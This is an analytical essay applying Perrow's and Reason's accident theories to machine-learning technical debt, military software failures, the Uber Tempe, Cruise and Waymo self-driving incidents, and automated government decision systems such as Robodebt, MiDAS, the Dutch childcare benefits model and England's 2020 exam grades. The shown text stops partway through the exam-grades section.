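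In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. One might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. A change in either affects what visitors click, and so affects how the other behaves. The systems can belong to different companies. If two investment firms each use a model to predict the stock market, a bug in one firm's model can influence what the other firm buys.

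These mechanisms are good evidence of interactive complexity but weaker evidence of tight coupling as Perrow defined it. When Sculley and colleagues write that undeclared consumers create "a hidden tight coupling", they mean dependence rather than speed. They consider feedback loops harder to detect when they develop gradually, and the lender might wait months for the first missed repayment, which would leave plenty of time to act if anyone understood the problem. The paper mentions one very fast failure, at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. But it doesn't say that machine learning was involved. Nor does it count how often any of these mechanisms causes a failure, which would require data such as outage logs.

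### Technical debt as a latent condition

There is a good case for calling technical debt a latent condition, because teams take it on by choice and it may do no harm for years. Reason accepted that the decisions behind latent conditions could be sensible, and Sculley and colleagues say that teams often have "sound strategic reasons" for debt. In one of their examples, which fits especially well, a team eases the change to a new product-numbering scheme by leaving both the old and the new numbers in its model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some products. The team chose to keep the old numbers and could have set a date for removing them.

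The argument against classifying this debt as a latent condition is that it was hidden. The repayment model came to depend on the income model's errors during training, without anyone at the lender deciding that it should. The income team didn't know about the dependence, and the repayment team had no reason to suspect the income estimates. An investigator could still blame the lender for not keeping a register of who uses each model, but the test doesn't count a missing rule that nobody had proposed. Sculley and colleagues also describe technical debt as common in machine learning, so its presence alone can't explain why one system failed and another didn't.

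Technical debt can support either classification, because the test treats recorded and unrecorded debt differently. If an engineer described a shortcut and what could go wrong, asked for time to fix it and was refused, the debt is a latent condition. If nobody knew about the dependence, the debt is part of the reason nobody anticipated the interaction. The 2015 paper doesn't count as a warning of every later failure, because it describes how such systems go wrong in general, not the weakness in a particular system. An investigator may therefore learn more from a team's list of postponed repairs than from its code.

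### How organisations get used to risk

Barkett and colleagues attribute organisations' tendency to let known weaknesses build up to the normalisation of deviance, an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. An organisation departs from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions people regard the practice as normal. This can happen without anyone being reckless, as the managers and engineers who authorised Challenger's last launch believed it was safe.

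The paper identifies four mechanisms, including production pressure and false assurance from past success. Production pressure shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to slow down. The night before the Challenger launch in January 1986, Morton Thiokol engineers had to argue that the cold made the flight unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Engineers had documented erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals for years, and each uneventful flight made the next one easier to approve.

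Structural secrecy is the loss of safety information between departments and levels of management, even when nobody means to hide it. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with Three Mile Island, and they illustrate eroded oversight with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees had done much of the plane's safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after software responding to faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed their noses down.

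The paper argues that all four mechanisms now operate at once in the leading AI companies. The companies compete to be first and treat benchmark scores and earlier releases without incident as evidence of safety. Their safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release. The companies also write and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to constrain them.

This argument favours Reason's account because it places the causes upstream and in the organisation. But it doesn't fit the test well, because Barkett and colleagues stress that the drift happens while people are following the rules. An investigator might find fifty small decisions, each reasonable and properly approved, and be unable to name one that weakened the defences.

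The argument's main limitation is that it reasons by analogy from three disasters outside AI. The paper uses these cases because investigators had documented them exceptionally well, and it acknowledges that they show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. It doesn't compare them with organisations that faced the same pressures and avoided disaster, an omission Perrow had also criticised in accident investigations. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in all five industries it covered. But if the mechanisms are that widespread, they can't alone explain why only some organisations have disasters.

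Barkett and colleagues concede that, for AI companies, "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, which could mean either that standards are slipping or that the companies are learning. Dating the revisions would be one way to tell which. They should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, and moves by competitors if standards are slipping. Barkett and colleagues leave this test to future research.

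### Accidents with military software

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) studied military accidents that offer closer comparisons because software contributed to all of them. He tested Perrow's theory against two rivals. High reliability theory holds that some organisations can operate hazardous technology safely through training, experience and a strong safety culture. Ding's own theory concerns an earlier stage, when armed forces buy and develop software. American military projects have typically followed the "waterfall" model, which fixes the requirements first and then proceeds through design, coding and testing in order. Users first try the software near the end, when changing the basic design is difficult and expensive.

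In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display didn't show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, recalled screaming at his boss that the display needed a rate-of-change indicator. Ding also reports evidence of the kind of interaction Perrow describes. Aegis may have reassigned the airliner's tracking number, which led the crew to read the altitude of an American aircraft that was landing. But Ding argues that the designers should have anticipated the danger of changing tracking numbers without an alert.

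Government auditors interviewed people about Aegis before the shootdown, and their report, published three weeks after it, listed many limitations in the testing. This evidence is therefore largely free of hindsight. But the criticisms Ding describes were about unrealistic tests, not the altitude display, so they are too general to meet the test for a warning.

In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had become confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy then surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. Nobody had consulted the Navy's human-factors experts when modernising the system.

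Maas had listed the Patriot air defence system's errors among the accidents to which researchers had applied Perrow's theory. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18C, killing three airmen. A Patriot radar also locked on to an F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the battery. Ding accepts that the loss of the F/A-18C fits Perrow's theory fairly well. When neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, they could produce false missile tracks, a problem that would have been hard to discover during development.

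False tracks did not contribute to the other two incidents. Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe, and a Defense Science Board task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. By the test, the Tornado shootdown looks like a latent-condition accident and the F/A-18C shootdown more like a system accident, although Patriots shot down both aircraft within two weeks of each other. Classifying a whole technology as prone to one kind of accident is therefore a poor way to judge individual accidents.

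Ding's fourth case was a success. In August 2021 the US Air Force planned the evacuation flights from Kabul with software from Kessel Run, its development unit, which works in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. When the growing number of flights overloaded the program, the team made several fixes within 12 hours with users' help.

Ding concludes that late feedback from users raises the risk of accidents and early feedback lowers it. This doesn't refute Perrow, because Ding thinks the way the military buys software can lead it to end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. He set himself a harder test by choosing accidents that other writers had used to illustrate the rival theories. But three accidents and one success, all American, can't show how many waterfall projects produced safe software, and the Kabul operation lasted only 17 days. Ding also acknowledges that today's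 AI differs in many ways from these older systems.

His remedy of frequent releases lets users find a confusing display early, but in an entangled machine-learning system each release may disrupt other models that had adapted to the previous version. Sculley and colleagues warn that moving quickly often creates technical debt. Kessel Run's engineers could test their changes in a separate staging area before releasing them. The lender's income team could do the same, but the test would reveal the faulty repayment limits only if it included the repayment model.

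## Crash investigations: the 2018 Uber test-vehicle death in Tempe and later robotaxi failures

Ding's cases involved older military software. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is a closer comparison, because self-driving cars rely on machine learning to recognise what is on the road. An Uber Advanced Technologies Group test car struck the woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. An employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

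The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the Tempe crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), tracks the software's errors in tenths of a second.

### The last six seconds

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its class and its tracking history (its past positions). Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using that history. It reclassified the woman repeatedly but never classified her as a pedestrian.

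| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
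| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second braking delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator turns the steering wheel |

A single position can't show that an object is moving sideways, so without a history the software usually assumed that the object was standing still. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Under both assumptions, it failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the road.

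Uber deliberately built in the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

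By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. At the hardest braking Uber allowed, 0.71 g, it needed about 87 feet to stop. Braking that hard immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, or perhaps given the woman time to walk clear. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.

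The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

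### Decisions before the crash

Uber's software didn't assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although it could sometimes predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB gives no date or reason for this design choice. Uber must have known that people jaywalk, because it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and used motorised dummies for practice. Operators also told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road.

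Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, in the investigation's public docket, Uber and Volvo considered these features incompatible with Uber's system. The Uber and Volvo radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. By December 2018, both systems could run together.

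Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its emergency braking, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The Uber car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the stated limit for the pedestrian feature. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is better evidence. It used the same model at the same speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

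In September and October 2017, Uber reduced the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and said one person could now do both jobs. The change allowed Uber to run more test cars, but the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet and no longer had a colleague who might notice them using a phone.

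Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Uber could not document how often it spot-checked them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations, who was responsible for safety, had no experience in safety management. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the group had a technical team for system safety but no separate division or manager for operational safety, which would have covered how it ran its tests.

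Arizona did little to make up for these weaknesses. An August 2015 executive order allowed companies to test automated cars without applying for approval. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required a written safety statement only if nobody was in the car. At the federal level, safety self-assessments were voluntary, and the regulator didn't evaluate the ones it received.

### The board's findings

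The NTSB found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had led to three contributing factors, which were poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works). Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's oversight was insufficient.

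In Reason's terms, the board named an active failure as the cause and treated the latent conditions as contributors. Its recommendations, however, emphasised the latent conditions. All six were addressed to organisations: the federal regulator, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators, and Uber. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that in April 2024 the board closed its recommendation that Uber finish setting up a safety management system. Another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving group by then.

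Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement. He refused to call the event an accident and wrote that the sequence "was predictable except for the exact time and place". Such a claim is easy to make in hindsight, so it needs support from documents written before the crash.

### Warnings

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones, according to its disciplinary records. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore knew about the weakness that later contributed to the death, and during the same period they removed the second operator from the company's test vehicles.

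Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, gave a more explicit warning in an email to executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that the recipients included the head of the self-driving division. Miller complained about the operators' behaviour and said that some seemed poorly trained or vetted. He also proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

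Miller's email became public almost a year before the board adopted its report, and the report doesn't mention it. Some of the email's claims are hard to match with the board's figures. Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. Uber's records for September 2016 to March 2018 list only 37 other crashes and incidents, or about two a month. But these records cover only cars that were driving themselves, so damage during manual driving could explain some of the gap.

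Miller's email counts as a warning about the operators under the test. Five days may not have been long enough to hire or reassign second operators, but Uber could have parked the cars, as it did everywhere the day after the crash. In the published excerpts, Miller doesn't mention the lost tracking history or the braking delay.

### Was Tempe a system accident?

There is a good case from the software alone for calling the Tempe crash a system accident in Perrow's sense. No sensor or system reported a fault. The software repeatedly reclassified the woman, and each change erased the history that might have revealed her path. It therefore recognised the danger so late that preventing a collision needed harder braking than Uber allowed. The braking rule then left the operator to handle the emergency without warning her of it. Each rule had a purpose, or at least did little harm on its own. The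 combination was also rare, as Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times and the records list no earlier collision with a pedestrian.

The same argument can include the operator's distraction. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people are poor at monitoring machines that seldom fail, so the software's good performance made her less likely to be watching when it did fail.

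The first of two problems with this case is that the loss of history may not have been necessary for the crash. Even when the software kept the woman in the same class long enough to use some history, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The misclassification and the missing provision for jaywalkers could have been enough to keep the software from predicting her path.

The second and more serious problem is that Uber didn't need to anticipate this interaction. It was testing unfinished software that it expected to make mistakes, and it had put an operator in the car to catch them, but that defence had already decayed. An inattentive operator could have missed almost any serious software error, however simple its cause. Nobody was watching the road, whereas Perrow's theory is about failures that get past people who are trying to control them.

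Applying the five questions gives these answers:

| Question | Answer for Tempe |
|---|---|
| Decision | Yes. Uber removed the second operator in autumn 2017 and chose to switch off Volvo's braking. |
| Warning | Yes for the operators, from the phone violations and Miller's email. Unknown for the software. |
| Combination | Several failures coincided, but software errors and inattentive operators were both part of ordinary testing. |
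| Understanding | The software's state was hidden, but the woman was in plain view. |
| Slack | Very little for the software; 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator. |

It is unusually clear that the operator could have understood the danger. Four nights after the crash, police recreated the scene with an officer holding a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same car slowly, could see her from 637 feet away. The operator only had to see a person in the road and brake, which required no knowledge of the software's object classes or tracking histories.

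Tempe was therefore a latent-condition accident. It would become a mixed case if internal documents showed that the software interaction was both necessary for the crash and unforeseen. The docket leaves some doubt that it was unforeseen, because Uber had planned various technical changes before the crash. The NTSB doesn't say whether keeping the tracking history was one of them. Researchers have used Tempe to compare methods of accident analysis, some of which reject the choice between latent-condition and system accounts.

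### Cruise, October 2023

Robotaxis carry passengers without an operator in the car, so they lack the defence that failed in Tempe. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise commissioned two outside reports and published them in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. It was programmed to respond by moving out of traffic, which is sensible after a minor collision but dangerous when a person is under the car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel focused on what Cruise had told regulators about the dragging, and criticised the company's leadership and judgement.

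There is some evidence that the dragging was a system accident. It required another driver's collision, an unusual position for the victim, a wrong classification and a rule that was normally safe, and it was over in seconds with nobody in the car to intervene. There is also some evidence of a latent condition. Someone at Cruise chose to let a car move after a crash without establishing where the injured person was, and an engineer might have recognised that danger in advance. The case is undetermined because the reports' published findings don't show whether anyone did, and the law firm's work was mainly about events after the crash.

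### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stalled at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service. News reports and videos showed the stopped cars, but the explanation for the stops came from Waymo.

Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

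A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the outage raises the number of requests from 5 a minute to 30. The backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting and the next car will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer, even though no car or employee has failed.

This failure is closer to Perrow's idea of a system accident than either earlier crash. Cars that were unconnected on the road were competing for the same staff, as parts of a chemical plant can depend on a shared supply. A precaution that made each car safer also helped block the streets when many cars used it at once.

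The coupling was looser, though. A stopped car usually leaves time to send help or suspend the service, and staff could tell that the city had lost power. A citywide outage is also a fairly obvious thing to plan for. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. This suggests that the company had not revised an upstream decision as it grew, but it doesn't show that there was a documented warning. Because there was time to intervene, the failure is not a clear system accident under the test. Without Waymo's internal planning documents, it is best classified as undetermined, although the interaction itself fits Perrow's account better than Reason's.

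In January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The local school district had already complained that the cars kept doing so after a software update. If a similar failure later injured a child, investigators could start from that dated warning.

### What an investigator with legal powers can find out

The NTSB can compel people to produce evidence, which mattered in the Tempe investigation. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. But tablet data showed no such activity, video showed her putting the phone in the console, and records police obtained from streaming companies showed a programme playing throughout the trip. A company's post-mortem might have repeated her account or simply blamed her. The NTSB also examined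 disciplinary files, training records and the reasons for removing the second operator.

This kind of access is especially useful for the warning question because it can show what a company knew before anyone was hurt. It can also help investigators tell whether something didn't happen or just wasn't recorded. Investigators could establish that Uber had no record of how often it made spot checks, which an outsider could not have established from a public statement.

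The investigation still relied partly on Uber, despite the investigators' legal powers. The company was a formal party to the investigation, supplied the software data and a playback of the crash, and ran the simulation showing that its revised software would have braked in time. Its employees also sat on the groups that wrote the automation and operations reports. The NTSB could check some of the vehicle data against Volvo's recorders, but Volvo's systems had not recorded how Uber's software had classified the woman.

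The investigation also left the classifier's behavior largely unexplained. According to one passage of the NTSB report, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. According to another, it could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, which explains why it made a wrong prediction but not why it misclassified her. Neither passage explains why the classification changed from vehicle to other to bicycle. The board could reconstruct each output and trace the decisions that made the outputs dangerous, but it did not explain how training had produced those outputs.

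## Public inquiries into government decision systems

Investigators of government software can often read the rule that caused the harm, which makes their job easier than the NTSB's was with Uber's classifier. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan used fixed rules to impose debts and fraud penalties, and England's 2020 exam grades came from a formula that the regulator published. Of the four systems discussed here, only the Dutch childcare benefits agency's included a trained model, and staff there also caused much harm by applying a strict rule by hand.

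### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match, the software could divide the annual income by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight of the year. But the law based the benefit on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

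Suppose, with simplified numbers, that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. She earns nothing while she is claiming, so she is entitled to the full $550. The software averages her annual income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by $450. Over 13 fortnights, it calculates a debt of $5,850 that she does not owe. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who claim benefits for part of a year rarely have.

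Before Robodebt, officers would often ask an employer for pay records when the figures didn't match. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the average themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't respond, the average stood. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

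This was not a system accident, because officials combined averaging, automatic notices and the reversed burden of proof on purpose, and the savings came from not paying staff to check. The three interacted, and they were much worse together than any of them alone. An officer who checked the average against payslips would have caught most of the false debts, and a demand for proof would have done less harm if the department had sent it only to people with a likely debt.

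In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the proposal's use of averaging did not fit the law. The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015, with an assurance that it needed no new legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

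The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July. According to APRA's overview of the report (2024), the commission found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act. It also examined why the government's lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner had failed to stop the scheme. In Reason's terms these bodies were defences, and at least one failed because an official deceived it.

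That finding came on 11 March 2026, when the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its report on six people the royal commission had referred to it. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. The NACC cleared the other four and did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial.

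Given these findings, "accident" is an odd word for Robodebt. It was not deliberate misuse either, since nobody seems to have wanted false debts. Reason's usual remedies depend on managers acting on a weakness once they know about it, but better reporting would not have helped much here because the people who received the advice kept it from others.

In September 2025, after new evidence emerged about what officials had known, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation in the class action it had settled in 2020.

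### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to look for fraud by unemployment claimants. The software compared claims with employers' records and, in many cases, also classified a discrepancy as fraud and set the penalty. According to Bridge Michigan, it was designed to operate without human oversight. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015.

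The best-known figure for its error rate is 93 per cent. It comes from the state's first review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 fraud findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then reviewed the rest. The final figures, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), are lower but cover far more cases:

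| How the agency made the original fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The two rows together show about 44,000 reversals, or 70 per cent of the cases. The gap between the rows doesn't measure the effect of having a person involved, because the agency didn't assign cases at random and investigators may have received clearer ones. But even with a person involved, the reversal rate was 44 per cent, which is very poor, so putting an investigator back on every case would not have been enough.

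The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. A mismatch between two records can show an overpayment, but it is weak evidence of intent. In other cases, an employer had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. Robodebt made the same error using a longer averaging period.

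Appeals resolved only 4,955 of roughly 67,700 fraud cases from the period, or about 7 per cent. This may be partly because many people did not know in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that Michigan's state auditor found the agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to people it accused, so they could not appeal by the deadline. Appeals that went ahead upheld the fraud finding only 8 per cent of the time.

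Missing data and missing staff may also have interacted. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a major fault in importing data, which meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. With nobody checking, the fault could do far more damage. If it had caused most of the false findings, MiDAS might be a mixed case. But findings were most often reversed over whether the person meant to cheat, which the software could not have determined even with complete data.

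It is harder to tell what warnings preceded the launch, because the reviews looked at individual cases and notices, not at who had approved automatic fraud findings or what those people had been told. The agency certainly had a financial incentive. MIRS News Service reported that its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. That incentive might have made officials slow to look for errors, but it isn't evidence that they knew of any.

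### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare. For years, if the tax authority's benefits office found a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution, it reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and left €200 of her contribution unpaid could owe all €10,000. Officials called this the "all-or-nothing" approach. The poorest parents received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest debts. If the office suspected intent or gross negligence, it refused a personal payment plan, and it could seize cars and force the sale of homes.

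The lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer, held an inquiry into what ministers and senior officials had known. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), or "Unprecedented injustice", contains a long series of dated warnings:

- In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills, recommended a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to work like a machine.
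- In 2009 the government's own lawyer, whom the office had asked about the all-or-nothing approach, advised it to assess each case individually and saw room for proportionate repayment.
- In August 2013 officials at the social affairs ministry wrote that full repayment was a very heavy punishment for parents who hadn't known the rules.
- In late 2014 officials told the responsible junior minister, Eric Wiebes, that the approach could cause parents serious financial trouble.
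- In March 2017 the office's own technical coordinator told its managers in a memo that they had made mistakes and should compensate parents. Nobody told Wiebes. The author was Sandra Palmen, who is now the junior minister in charge of compensation.

The trained model came into use in April 2013. According to a letter to parliament from the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), staff trained it on thousands of applications that they had already found correct or incorrect. It used a few dozen indicators, such as income and the distance between home and nursery, to give each application a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05. Each month caseworkers checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without seeing the scores or the reasons for them. Payment had to wait until they finished.

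One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it partly because of a recent fraud by a Bulgarian gang and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. This indicator alone could not put an application at the top of the list. The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

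In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator and, after hearing the office's explanation, said that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could have discriminatory effects. The office kept using the indicator for childcare benefits until October 2018, and stopped because it no longer helped to predict errors.

The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) later found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whose childcare or rent benefits caseworkers had checked after the model selected them. A second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality because it measured how long someone had been in the country. Other teams had also used the risk scores in their fraud investigations, although the ministry had denied this four months earlier.

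The model interacted with the strict all-or-nothing rule in a way its designers apparently did not intend. They wanted to catch errors early, before an overpayment grew into a large debt, but under this rule, finding a small error could create one. The office also lost documents that parents had sent, then corrected their benefit as if they had sent nothing. Cases that the model selected became new training examples, which could have reinforced its earlier choices, although staff also added some randomly chosen applications.

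The courts were part of a slower feedback loop. The office chose the strict approach, and the highest administrative court accepted it. The office took the rulings as permission to continue, and officials told ministers that the law left no alternative. The court changed its position only in October 2019.

These loops existed, but they ran for years while people kept describing the damage. Much of the damage did not require the model. In fraud investigations of childcare providers, the office stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents before looking at their individual files. Senior officials discussed an assumption that 80 per cent of such parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no figures to support it.

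By March 2026 the government had recognised more than 43,000 of 69,000 applicants as victims, and parents had received just over €40,000 each on average, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). About 19,000 had applied for further damages, and 3,300 had received them. In September Palmen intervened again because the foundation handling most of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

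In November 2025, a court in The Hague also held the state liable to three children of one victim, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The court reportedly found that the state could have foreseen how hard the mounting debts would hit the whole family. The ruling doesn't automatically extend to other children.

### England's 2020 exam grades

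When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams. He directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep the spread of grades similar to that of previous years. Teachers sent in a predicted grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject.

For A levels, the exams that decide university places, Ofqual's model started with a school's grades in the subject over the previous three years. It adjusted them if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Then it assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order. Suppose the calculation gives a class of 20 one A*, four As, eight Bs, six Cs and one fail. The pupil ranked first gets the A* and the pupil ranked last fails, even if the teacher predicted a C. In larger classes, the teacher's predicted grades had no influence.

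The statistical method doesn't work for small classes. A school that enters four pupils a year has only 12 results from three years, too few to predict the next four. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, and combined them with the statistical results for classes of up to about 15. Teachers' grades were generous on the whole, and very small classes were more common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

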